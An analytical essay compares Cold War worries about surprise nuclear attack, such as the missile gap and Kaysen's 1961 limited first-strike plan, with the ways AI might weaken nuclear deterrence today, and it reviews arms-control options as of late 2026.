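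The press soon learned of the secret report. Eisenhower insisted that it mattered no more than the work of other study groups, but the report added to a public impression that the country was in danger. When Congress printed it almost 20 years later, the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) ranked it among the most influential documents in modern American strategy.

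### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

Albert Wohlstetter, who had led the RAND study, took the argument to a wider audience in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He disputed the common belief that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. He argued that many people were counting the weapons a country owned instead of those it could still use after an attack.

The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even someone with 10,000 missiles would have to be mad to attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were in very strong shelters at ten different places, each would have only about a one in a million chance of surviving. With 1,000 missiles aimed at each shelter, each missile would need only about a 1.4% chance of destroying it to produce those odds.

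He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear:

1. Operate safely and affordably in peacetime.
2. Survive the enemy's attack.
3. Receive a decision to retaliate.
4. Reach enemy territory with enough fuel.
5. Get past the enemy's fighters and missile defences.
6. Destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation.

A weapon that did well at one hurdle could do badly at another. Wohlstetter expected the new Polaris missile submarines to survive an attack very well, but feared that the enemy would jam their communications or destroy the stations that sent their orders. Their small missiles might also be less effective against people in shelters. He estimated that five half-megaton warheads could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but it would take about 60 if everyone had a strong shelter.

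Spreading bombers over more airfields was not enough either. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

### Blackett and the case against a delicate balance

Wohlstetter named many people who thought the balance was stable, including Winston Churchill, the diplomat George Kennan and the British physicist and Nobel laureate Patrick Blackett, who had advised the armed forces during the Second World War. Blackett wrote that if strategic air power had abolished world war, the West urgently needed to find out "how little effort must be put into it to keep global war abolished".

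Wohlstetter's best argument against Blackett was that he had underestimated the importance of military secrets. In his 1956 book, Blackett thought it fairly safe to assume that the military had no secret invention that would change the overall situation. A few pages later, he doubted a report that the United States could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. By 1958 it was common knowledge that the United States could make one, which undermined Blackett's calculations about how well airfields would survive.

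Secrecy also misled Wohlstetter, who expected a vast increase in what the Soviet Union could deliver with little warning. Neither he nor Blackett knew how few intercontinental missiles the Soviets were about to build. Blackett was wrong about what such a missile could do to an airfield, but right that an attack was not close.

Wohlstetter and Blackett also disagreed about what would deter Soviet leaders. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders expected to lose fewer in a nuclear war, and feared a disaster if they waited, they might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk. The pessimists make the same argument about a desperate leader, while Blackett was closer to the optimists.

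### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The table shows how American estimates of the Soviet force as of about mid-1961 changed over time.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers expected by about mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 |
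| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| May 1961 (CIA only) | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The first two figures come from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), and the third from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The fourth comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies. The actual number is from Day's *Of myths and missiles*, a history of the episode. The 1960 estimate was at least 35 times the actual number.

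The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the United States never had fewer intercontinental missiles in service than the Soviet Union during this period. The first American missile entered service in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one.

American analysts had good evidence of Soviet missile tests but very little evidence of where the missiles were being deployed. They reasonably concluded that failing to find launch sites in such a large and secretive country did not mean there were none. They also assumed that Soviet leaders would build missiles as fast as they could. But Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome first type and wait for a better one.

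Some people also had reasons to prefer high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and Kennedy wanted to win the 1960 election. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

A small team of American military and intelligence analysts got close to the truth much earlier, reporting in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. But the agencies did not accept this for more than a year. In September 1961, Air Force intelligence still insisted that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and that they seriously threatened American nuclear forces.

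### Which vulnerability was real?

The RAND study had shown that American airfields were fragile, but the large Soviet missile force that was supposed to threaten them did not exist. Five hundred missiles would have been enough to aim more than 16 at each of the 30 home bases in the 1954 plan, but the four that existed could have hit at most four bases in the first salvo.

In May 1961 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union also had 150 heavy and 950 medium bombers, though they would have taken hours to reach the United States and many lacked the range for a return trip. A surprise attack that avoided the American warning system could still have done great damage, but it would have been very hard to coordinate.

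The same distinction matters for claims about AI. A submarine is easy to destroy once an attacker finds it, but that does not mean anyone can find it. A government that treats the first as evidence of the second could spend years preparing for an opponent that does not exist, as the United States did.

### The plan for a limited first strike in 1961

By the summer of 1961, satellites and other intelligence had begun to show how weak the Soviet missile force was. The American Prospect (1994) published the record of a July meeting at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a first strike. Some of them apparently believed that the United States would have a large enough missile lead for such a strike to succeed in late 1963.

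The timing was dangerous. In June, Khrushchev had given the Western powers until December to agree to a new status for West Berlin, and in August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. If fighting broke out, American and allied troops would probably lose, and the president would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The existing war plan, SIOP-62, gave him very little choice. It could send more than 3,400 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies, even if China had stayed out of the war. The military estimated that the plan would kill about half the Soviet population (Unredacted, *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets*, 2011).

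Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought no president would order this after losing a battle in Germany. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, proposed a much smaller surprise attack on the forces that could reach the United States:

| Target | Aim points | When the bombers would strike |
|---|---|---|
| Home bases of Soviet bombers | 46 | First wave |
| ICBM sites | 16 | First wave |
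| Bases where bombers would refuel | 26 | About an hour later |

The first wave had 62 aim points, but 21 of them were close enough to another for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen allowed for a quarter of the aircraft failing on the way, which raised the number to 55. The bombers would spread out, fly in low to avoid radar and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of each other.

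He estimated that the first raid would kill between 500,000 and one million people in the Soviet Union. The United States would keep most of its weapons in reserve and tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities if he spared American ones.

Soviet missiles were slow to fire, which helped the plan. That September, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that a fuelled missile with an alert crew could launch in five to ten minutes, but one on routine standby could take up to three hours.

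### Why Kennedy did not use it

Kaysen thought there was "a fair probability" of substantial success, but he did not promise that every Soviet weapon would be destroyed. If each of the 62 aim points in the first wave had an 87% chance of being hit, the average the military expected under SIOP-62, about eight would survive, and the chance of hitting all 62 would be roughly one in 5,600.

A few surviving Soviet weapons would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Kaysen wrote that "in thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill." He calculated that a few megatons on New York and Chicago could kill between 5 and 13 million Americans, and he put the yield of a single Soviet ICBM at seven megatons.

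Europe was in even more danger. Kaysen allowed 25 aim points for what seem to have been the Soviet medium-range missiles that threatened it. The joint intelligence estimate later that month identified about 50 sites for these missiles in the western Soviet Union and put the probable total at 75. Kaysen's plan therefore apparently underestimated the missiles that could reach America's allies, although American intelligence had overestimated those that could reach the United States.

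Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reports that Kennedy then sent the military a list of questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, advised him to strike first if nuclear war was inevitable and the Air Force had located the main Soviet targets. But Power also doubted that the Soviet Union had as few missiles as the latest intelligence suggested, so he was unsure what a first strike would have to hit.

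General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan and tacitly rejected Kaysen's. He argued that the United States could not fight a more controlled nuclear war while so many of its weapons were vulnerable, because it would have to use them quickly or lose them.

Meanwhile Kennedy was looking for a way to avoid war, and on 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Four days later the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that any Soviet move triggering American retaliation would be "an act of self-destruction". He did not reveal how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but he made clear that Washington no longer believed Khrushchev's boasts.

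The episode is good evidence that a small chance of retaliation can deter even a much stronger state. The United States has probably never had a better opportunity to disarm a major nuclear rival, and Kennedy did not take it. But the crisis ended before he had to choose between a first strike and defeat in Berlin, so it is weaker evidence of what a more desperate leader would do.

### Alert bombers and airborne patrols

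Fear of a surprise attack led the United States to keep some of its bombers on alert. By 1961 the alert force included about a third of the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, carrying nearly half the weapons. In one official simulation of a Soviet attack, the opening strikes destroyed about half the bomber bases worldwide and 1,255 aircraft, but only about 14% of the alert force.

Launching bombers on warning also raised the risk of acting on a false alarm. Kaysen calculated that bombers launched by mistake would fly for about six hours before needing a further order to continue. If recalled then, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they were ready to launch again. He feared that leaders would be reluctant to accept that an alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country weaker during a crisis.

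In the early 1960s the Air Force also kept some armed bombers in the air all the time, usually about a dozen B-52s, or less than 3% of its B-52 force. Wohlstetter had found in 1958 that many people believed a third of the force was always airborne, when the real figure was about 4% and included unarmed training flights. He had warned that a large airborne alert would be very expensive and would cause accidents.

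During the Cold War, the United States flew patrols of B-52s armed with nuclear weapons, and several crashed. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In 1966 another collided with a refuelling plane over Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen and scattering plutonium over farmland. Two years later a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and the United States ended the patrols.

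None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. But the Thule patrols watched over a radar station meant to warn of a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the station, American commanders might have lost contact with the station and detected an explosion at the same time, as they would have expected at the start of a war.

### Building missiles against the gap

The United States put medium-range Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe partly to reassure allies after Sputnik. Wohlstetter thought they were a poor answer because they stood in the open near the Soviet Union, took time to fuel and would often need two governments' agreement to fire. They matched Soviet rockets with American ones, but probably would not have survived a Soviet attack to retaliate.

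The build-up of intercontinental missiles continued after the gap that had helped to justify it was gone. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that Power wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The United States built about 1,000, even though it knew by then that the Soviet force had been tiny. The Soviet Union, which had good reason to feel exposed, went on to build a very large force.

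### Polaris, silos and satellites

Three developments did most to calm American fears.

The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, four years after the Navy began the programme in earnest. By September 1961 Polaris submarines carried 80 missiles. Unlike the bombers, the submarines did not need warning of an attack to survive it. Polaris did not solve every problem on Wohlstetter's list, and the Navy had to build special transmitters and aircraft to communicate with the submarines. The Soviet Union got less protection from its own early missile submarines, because American submarines could often follow them.

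Minuteman missiles went into underground silos from 1962. Missiles were then so inaccurate that an attacker could expect to use several for each silo it destroyed. American intelligence had expected the danger to peak in mid-1961 and hardened bases to end it soon afterward.

Reconnaissance satellites, which returned their first pictures in August 1960, reassured Americans by showing that the missile gap did not exist. They also helped to locate Soviet missiles and bombers, which made Kaysen's plan possible and the Soviet Union less secure. Better sensors today may likewise show a government that its rival is not preparing to attack, while improving that government's chances of attacking the rival successfully.

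### Which of Wohlstetter's hurdles could AI affect?

Wohlstetter's list is a useful way to compare the two periods, because it covers everything between owning a weapon and retaliating with it.

| Hurdle | Main problem around 1960 | What AI could change now |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime operation | Cost, accidents and false alarms | Fear of AI could push states towards higher alert; AI could also help to recognise false alarms |
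| Surviving an attack | Bombers on known airfields | It could help to find mobile launchers, and to a lesser extent submarines |
| Receiving the order | Few command posts and unreliable links | It could help attackers break into networks, and defenders repair them |
| Reaching enemy territory | Bombers needed tankers or overseas bases | Little, because most modern missiles have enough range |
| Getting past defences | Fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | It could improve missile defence and make it cheaper |
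| Destroying the target | Shelters and evacuation | Little, because few countries have shelters for most of their people |

AI could therefore affect four of the six directly, and the effects multiply. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads. If 30% survive an attack, 80% of those receive a launch order and 90% of those get past the defences, 216 reach their targets. If AI helped the attacker halve each of these percentages, only 27 would, an eighth as many, even though no single change would be a breakthrough.

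Twenty-seven warheads could still destroy more than 20 cities. Blackett would probably have considered that more than enough for deterrence, while Wohlstetter would have asked how confident the defender could be that the number of warheads would not fall further.

The fourth hurdle was the most important in the RAND study because it was the reason for basing bombers overseas. Long-range missiles have mostly removed both that hurdle and the need to keep weapons close to an enemy, though India's submarines are an exception.

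### Larger rival forces and a third nuclear power

| | Around 1961 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The main American rival's long-range missiles | Four Soviet ICBM launchers | 324 Russian and 775 Chinese land-based launchers of various ranges, plus submarines |
| What most of the American force consists of | Aircraft, about 84% of its bombers and missiles | Submarine missiles, which carry about 55% of deployed warheads |
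| Main nuclear powers | Two | Three |
| Time needed to build a new threat | Often a year or more for each missile site | Possibly very little, if the improvement is in software |
| What satellites can check | Missile sites and airfields | Missile sites, satellites and ships, but not algorithms |

A strike on Kaysen's 62 aim points would fall far short of disarming Russia or China today. Their forces are much larger than the Soviet long-range force of 1961 and include mobile launchers and submarines, which were rare or missing then. The United States, by contrast, now deploys roughly half as many warheads as in SIOP-62, but far more of them are on submarines.

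North Korea is closer to the Soviet Union of 1961, because it has a small force and its opponent has far better intelligence. Lieber and Press (2021), in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, point out that even the Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing to build a secure retaliatory force. They expect the process to be similarly slow and dangerous for newer nuclear states.

A third major power makes a first strike harder in one way, because the attacker must still deter the power it does not strike. An attack on China's mobile launchers could use so many American warheads that fewer than 200 deployed warheads would be left to deter Russia until the United States could load more. Kennedy did not have this problem, since China had no nuclear weapons until 1964.

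But a third power also makes it harder for all three to feel safe. American planners may want enough weapons to survive an attack by Russia and China together, and each of those countries would then think the American force was larger than the United States needed.

### Why software is harder to count

The missile gap lasted almost four years and ended because missile sites could be photographed. The sites were large, and the 1961 estimate assumed that even a fast programme would take about 18 months to bring one into service. American analysts therefore expected to see the construction if the Soviet Union began a crash programme.

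A rival could improve its tracking software in a few weeks without building anything. The Modern War Institute makes a similar comparison with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion, but some senior officials still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. No comparable physical sample can show that a rival's AI has crossed an important threshold, and even its developers may not be sure.

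In the 1950s, analysts assumed the Soviet Union would probably build what it could, and so they saw an arms gap that did not exist. AI could lead to the same mistake if someone sees a powerful model and assumes that a rival has already turned it into a working submarine tracker.

Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the bomb and missile programmes. The companies' public models and research give rivals more evidence than the Soviet Union ever offered. But rivals can learn only about general AI ability this way, and little about what a military has done with it in secret.

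A disarming strike would still need a lot of hardware, and a rival could count much of it. An AI gap would therefore be easiest to exaggerate and hardest to disprove where the attacker already has the sensors and only needs to make better use of their data.

### RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy

Seventy-two years after the study of bomber bases, RAND returned to the same history in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). The paper warns against an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It argues that the race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

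In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to apply this idea to AI by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep later choices open, and they do not propose to win the AI race or slow it down.

The lesson applies best to nuclear forces themselves. Wohlstetter complained that Americans wanted to answer a Soviet rocket with an American rocket, when they should have asked what would survive an attack. A country that is behind in AI can keep its deterrent without catching up, and it may do better to buy decoys, send another submarine to sea or change how its missile trucks move.

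The parallel applies less well to the AI industry. Large data centres resemble the bomber bases of 1954 because they are expensive, easy to find and few in number. But a company can copy a model to a safe place much more easily than the Air Force could duplicate a bomber, though the company would still need enough chips to run the copy. A surviving data centre also does not threaten an attacker in the way a surviving submarine does. An old missile can still destroy a modern city, whereas an AI system that is a year behind may be of little use against a better one.

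The Cold War is also a worrying precedent for how deterrence becomes stable. Polaris and hardened silos helped, but they arrived alongside a huge arms race and crises over Berlin and Cuba. The superpowers had several years to fix their weaknesses, partly because the missiles they feared were slow to build. If AI exposed a country's mobile launchers or command network, that country might have to respond in months. Even Polaris, a famously fast programme, took four years to put its first submarine on patrol.

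## What could governments do to reduce the danger?

A country that cannot wait four years for a new submarine could try to reduce the threat by agreement instead, but as of late 2026 there are few talks to join. It could also make its forces harder to find or cut off, which needs nobody else's consent but can be expensive.

### Where arms control stands in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the world's two largest arsenals are now without limits for the first time in more than half a century.

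President Putin had offered to keep to the limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement, but President Trump declined. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The talks still had not begun in late September. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that the Kremlin expects any negotiation to take a long time.

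On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits and no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three countries have held a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results.

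China has long refused to join the United States and Russia in arms cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it will negotiate, which is a small hint of movement. Trump said China had asked the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its build-up. On Kristensen and Korda's estimates, that would leave about 1,700 usable American warheads, nearly three times China's total but far fewer than Russia's 4,400. Washington would be unlikely to accept unless Russia made cuts too.

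Two-way nuclear talks have also lapsed. Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China and the United States last held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

The table compares the main proposals for new agreements.

| Proposal | What it would protect against | Could a rival check compliance? | Who would give up most |
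|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | A launch by a faulty machine | Hardly, because software is hidden | States that fear losing their leaders |
| Notice of underwater drones | Accidents that look like attacks | Partly, by looking for undeclared drones | States that send drones far from home |
| Limits on warheads and missiles | Large disarming strikes | Yes, with satellites and inspectors | China under a freeze; the United States and Russia under cuts |
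| Limits on interceptors in orbit | Missile defence that stops weak retaliation | Partly, because an interceptor could pass for another satellite | The United States |
| Limits on radar satellites | Tracking of mobile launchers | Their number, but not their software | The United States and private companies |
| Submarine sanctuaries | Attacks on submarines near home | Hardly, without revealing submarines | The United States and its allies |

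### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

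Trump and Xi have since gone further on AI in general. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes a September 2026 agreement to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding about military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him saying both that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI must not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would leave far more room for automation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

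A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons could stop a faulty program from starting a nuclear war by itself. But it does little to protect retaliatory forces, because both countries could keep the promise while using AI to hunt submarines or to produce the warning on which a president has four minutes to act.

A pledge to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions is also impossible to verify from outside, and the countries that have made one are those it restricts least. Horowitz lists the United States, China, Britain and France as having done so, but not Russia. He expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to resist such agreements, because an automatic trigger could let them strike back even if their leaders were killed. Russia's Perimeter system and North Korea's 2022 law suggest he is right.

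Horowitz thinks it may be easier to share technology or good practice that makes AI safer without making it more capable. A reluctant state might accept such help, though he concedes that nobody yet knows how it would work technically.

### Rules for underwater drones

A drone approaching a submarine base could be off course, spying or preparing an attack. If its owner blames a software failure, the other side has little reason to believe the explanation.

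Horowitz proposes an agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which used notification and information-sharing to stop naval encounters from escalating. He thinks the original slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. A new version would encourage countries to tell each other about autonomous systems they had deployed. It would work best in peacetime, and nobody could confirm how autonomous a drone was.

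Hayes (2018), in *Off the Beach*, proposes a more ambitious plan, a form of traffic control for straits. Every submerged vessel, including drones, would announce itself before passing through. Coastal states would pool data from navies, shipping companies and fisheries, treat undeclared vessels as potentially hostile, and use drones to follow them out.

Requiring missile submarines to announce their passage through straits would do more harm than good. It would give an opponent an ideal place to start trailing them, and China's submarines have to use such straits to reach the open Pacific. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to drones. Even then, a navy would have to give up secret drone patrols in the straits, and it could easily break the rule if the coastal states' sensors were poor.

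Notification takes little effort and might keep a lost drone from becoming a crisis, though it would not make any submarine harder to find. It also depends on the other side answering when called. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China and the United States have also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may prove more useful than the AI safety channel.

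Alexander MacDonald (2024), in *A Menu of Arctic Specific Confidence Building and Arms Control Measures*, argues that governments need this kind of routine contact before they can negotiate real limits. (He is not the Thomas MacDonald who modelled the hunt for mobile launchers.) The Arctic states' military chiefs began meeting in 2012, but Western states stopped military contacts with Russia in the region after it annexed Crimea in 2014.

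### Limits on warheads, interceptors and satellites

The simplest proposal is for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers, as Daryl Kimball urges in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Satellites can count silos and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile, so checking the second promise would require inspectors. The United States has roughly 1,900 usable warheads in storage and could load many of them onto missiles it already has. A freeze would keep them in storage. But it would also fix China at about a sixth of the American total, so Beijing would probably want something more in return.

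Cutting the number of warheads would make mobile launchers safer, but better tracking could cancel the benefit. If AI halved the area each Chinese launcher might be in, an attacker would need about 800 warheads to attack them all instead of almost 1,600. A treaty that halved deployed warheads would then leave the launchers no safer than before. Warhead limits can delay the effects of better tracking, but launchers would still need decoys and movement to survive.

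Hayes suggests limiting each missile on a submarine to one warhead. This would reduce a country's ability to strike first far more than its ability to retaliate. The four or five American submarines on hard alert would carry 80 to 100 warheads in total instead of about 400, too few to attack China's silos. Yet a single submarine could still destroy 20 cities. The United States would give up the most, and it would have to let foreign inspectors look under the nose cones of its missiles.

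He also suggests that each country keep only one or two missile submarines, with one in port and one at sea. That would be a mistake if submarines became easier to find, because an attacker would need to find only one boat.

A limit on interceptors in orbit could still allow a small defence. By Stein and colleagues' formula, 1,000 interceptors could engage three or four missiles launched together if each burned for 190 seconds. That might help against North Korea but would make little difference to a large Chinese retaliation. A treaty set a precedent by limiting American and Soviet missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. But any limit would conflict with Trump's order for a shield against all countries, and inspectors might have to examine satellites before launch to confirm what they were.

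Limits on radar satellites look much less promising. Armies use them in conventional wars, and companies such as ICEYE sell their images for civilian purposes. An agreement could limit the number of satellites but not the quality of the software that searches the images. It would also make other agreements harder to check, because governments use satellites to count each other's missiles.

### Submarine sanctuaries

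A submarine sanctuary is an area where rivals agree not to hunt a country's missile submarines. In 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed limits on Western anti-submarine operations in the northern waters that his fleets used. Regehr (2018), in *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic*, thinks the idea is worth reviving. If Russia's missile submarines were safe in their bastions, Russia would have less reason to send them into the open Atlantic and Pacific, where they would be closer to American and European coasts and could strike with less warning.

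American officials rejected the Soviet proposals, arguing that geography gave each country's navy different needs. Some people in the submarine community suspected a trick, and one article in the Naval Submarine League's archive linked the campaign for such zones to Soviet disinformation.

Verification is a deeper problem. To prove that its attack submarines were staying out of a sanctuary, the United States would have to reveal where they were. If Russia could detect every intruder without American help, it would need the sanctuary much less. Hayes therefore considers sanctuaries even less practical now than when people first proposed them.

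*Partitioning nuclear oceans*, a paper from the ACDIS research programme at the University of Illinois, suggests surrounding each country's patrol zone with an internationally monitored picket line. The line would mainly confirm that nuclear-armed submarines had not crossed it. According to the paper, experts would first have to study whether the technology could do this.

Patchy monitoring could still discourage routine violations. If the defender had a 10% chance of catching each intrusion, a navy that sent ten submarines a year into the zone would have a 65% chance of being caught at least once. But the defender might keep quiet, since accusing the intruder would reveal what its sensors could detect.

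A sanctuary would be useful mainly because it would prevent an attacker from following missile submarines in peacetime and already being in position when a war started. It would not keep attack submarines out once the war began. At 20 kilometres an hour, they could arrive from 1,000 kilometres away in about two days, but they would then have to start searching, which takes months in Stefanick's example.

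Such a zone would be harder to agree on in the South China Sea, where it would also give China's attack submarines a refuge. ACDIS's plan would let other warships enter a zone as long as they did not trail missile submarines. This would suit the US Navy better, but China could not tell whether an American captain was following an attack submarine or a missile submarine.

### Should the United States improve its counterforce weapons?

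Lieber and Press think the United States should avoid cutting its arsenal and should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces. They argue that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, so a country that stops competing cannot assume its rivals will stop too. If deterrence fails, destroying some of the enemy's weapons could save millions of lives. An American president might also find it easier to stand by an ally if the United States could limit damage to itself.

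Regehr disagrees, arguing that threatening missile submarines gives their owner a reason to build more of them and to fire early in a crisis, before losing them. He also argues that China could not credibly disarm the United States, so American trailing of Chinese submarines is an attempt to take away China's ability to retaliate. China's arsenal has grown a great deal since he wrote in 2018, but it still could not destroy the American submarines at sea.

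Much of the disagreement is about how much counterforce would reduce the damage from a nuclear war and how much it would raise the chance of one. If it halved the damage, it would be worth having as long as it did not double the chance of war. If it prevented only a tenth of the damage, an increase of just over a tenth in the chance of war would cancel the benefit.

That makes the case for counterforce strongest against North Korea, whose arsenal is small enough for a strike to prevent much of the damage. It is much weaker against Russia, which could lose most of its weapons and still destroy the United States as a functioning country. China is in between and moving towards Russia's position. Unfortunately, many of the same satellites and weapons would threaten all three.

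Restraint has a weakness too, because rivals cannot always see it. They can see that the United States has cancelled a missile, but not that it has stopped trailing submarines or improving its tracking software. The United States could therefore stop that work, give up a real advantage and leave its rivals just as frightened.

### Why a leading state might accept limits

A government that is ahead in submarines and AI has a reason to refuse sanctuaries, because it would lose an advantage and gain little protection for its own missile submarines, which are already safe. Regehr quotes American submarine commanders who said in 2018 that their main role was to hold an adversary's "strategic assets at risk". In the 1980s, the threat to Soviet missile submarines also kept Soviet attack submarines near home.

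The limits would be easier to accept as part of a trade. Disarming Conflict's *Banning nuclear attack submarines from the Arctic* describes a proposal by Anatoli Diakov and Frank von Hippel. Russia would keep its northern missile submarines in the Arctic, and the United States would keep its attack submarines out of the Russian side. The United States would gain more warning of an attack and have fewer missile submarines to look for in the Atlantic. The United States might also agree to limits on orbital interceptors if China stopped building silos, since satellites can observe both.

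Trailing missile submarines also ties up attack submarines that the US Navy needs elsewhere. Regehr reports that military planners have assumed it takes five attack submarines to track one missile submarine. If China sent five missile submarines to sea in a crisis, following them all would take 25 attack submarines, half the number the US had in 2022. A promise not to trail them would free those attack submarines for other work.

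The leader would also benefit if its rival became less frightened. Missiles that Russia or China launched on a false alarm would probably be aimed at the United States, so Americans would be safer if limits on counterforce persuaded either country to wait for proof of an attack. But the United States would make its concession immediately, while its rival could keep its missiles on alert. To address this, an agreement could start small and expire after a few years unless both sides renewed it.

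### Making forces safer without an agreement

A country can make its submarines harder to find at almost no cost by varying where they go. For the 180-day search, Stefanick assumed that the attacker knew which fifth of the area each boat was in. Without that knowledge, the search would take about 900 days. Random routes help India less, because its submarines have to stay within missile range of their targets.

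Keeping more boats at sea costs much more. Regehr cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of over $80 billion for 12 new American missile submarines, or about $7 billion each, excluding weapons and running costs. That was in 2018, and the price has probably risen. The United States owns 14 boats to keep eight to ten at sea, while Britain owns four to keep one at sea. At $7 billion a boat, keeping one more at sea would cost about $10–12 billion at the American ratio and $28 billion at the British one.

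Faster repairs could keep more of the existing submarines at sea all the time, which would be less alarming than sending extra ones out in a crisis.

For communications, having links with different weaknesses matters more than having many links. If a shared flaw gives an attacker a 90% chance of blocking every existing radio link, another link with the same flaw would add nothing. An independent link that the attacker also had a 90% chance of blocking would cut the chance of losing every link to 81%, and a second independent link would cut it to 73%. A government that trusted these links would have less reason to delegate launch authority or to launch before an attack arrived.

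The same reasoning favors using more than one kind of hiding place. If a new detector gave an attacker a 95% chance of destroying a whole submarine fleet, adding a separate force of missile trucks with only a 10% chance of surviving would reduce the attacker's chance of destroying both to about 86%. Trucks suit a large country with remote roads better than Britain. Silos are a poorer supplement because a government that fears losing them may fire on warning of an attack.

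Some of these measures could frighten a rival. For example, an extra American submarine normally brings another 80 to 100 warheads that can destroy silos. The United States could instead spread the same number of warheads over more submarines, so that Russia and China would face no more warheads than before. Fifteen submarines with 60 warheads each carry as many as ten with 90, but an attacker would have five more to find. Regehr points out that Russia's plan to put more warheads on fewer submarines made each one a more tempting target.
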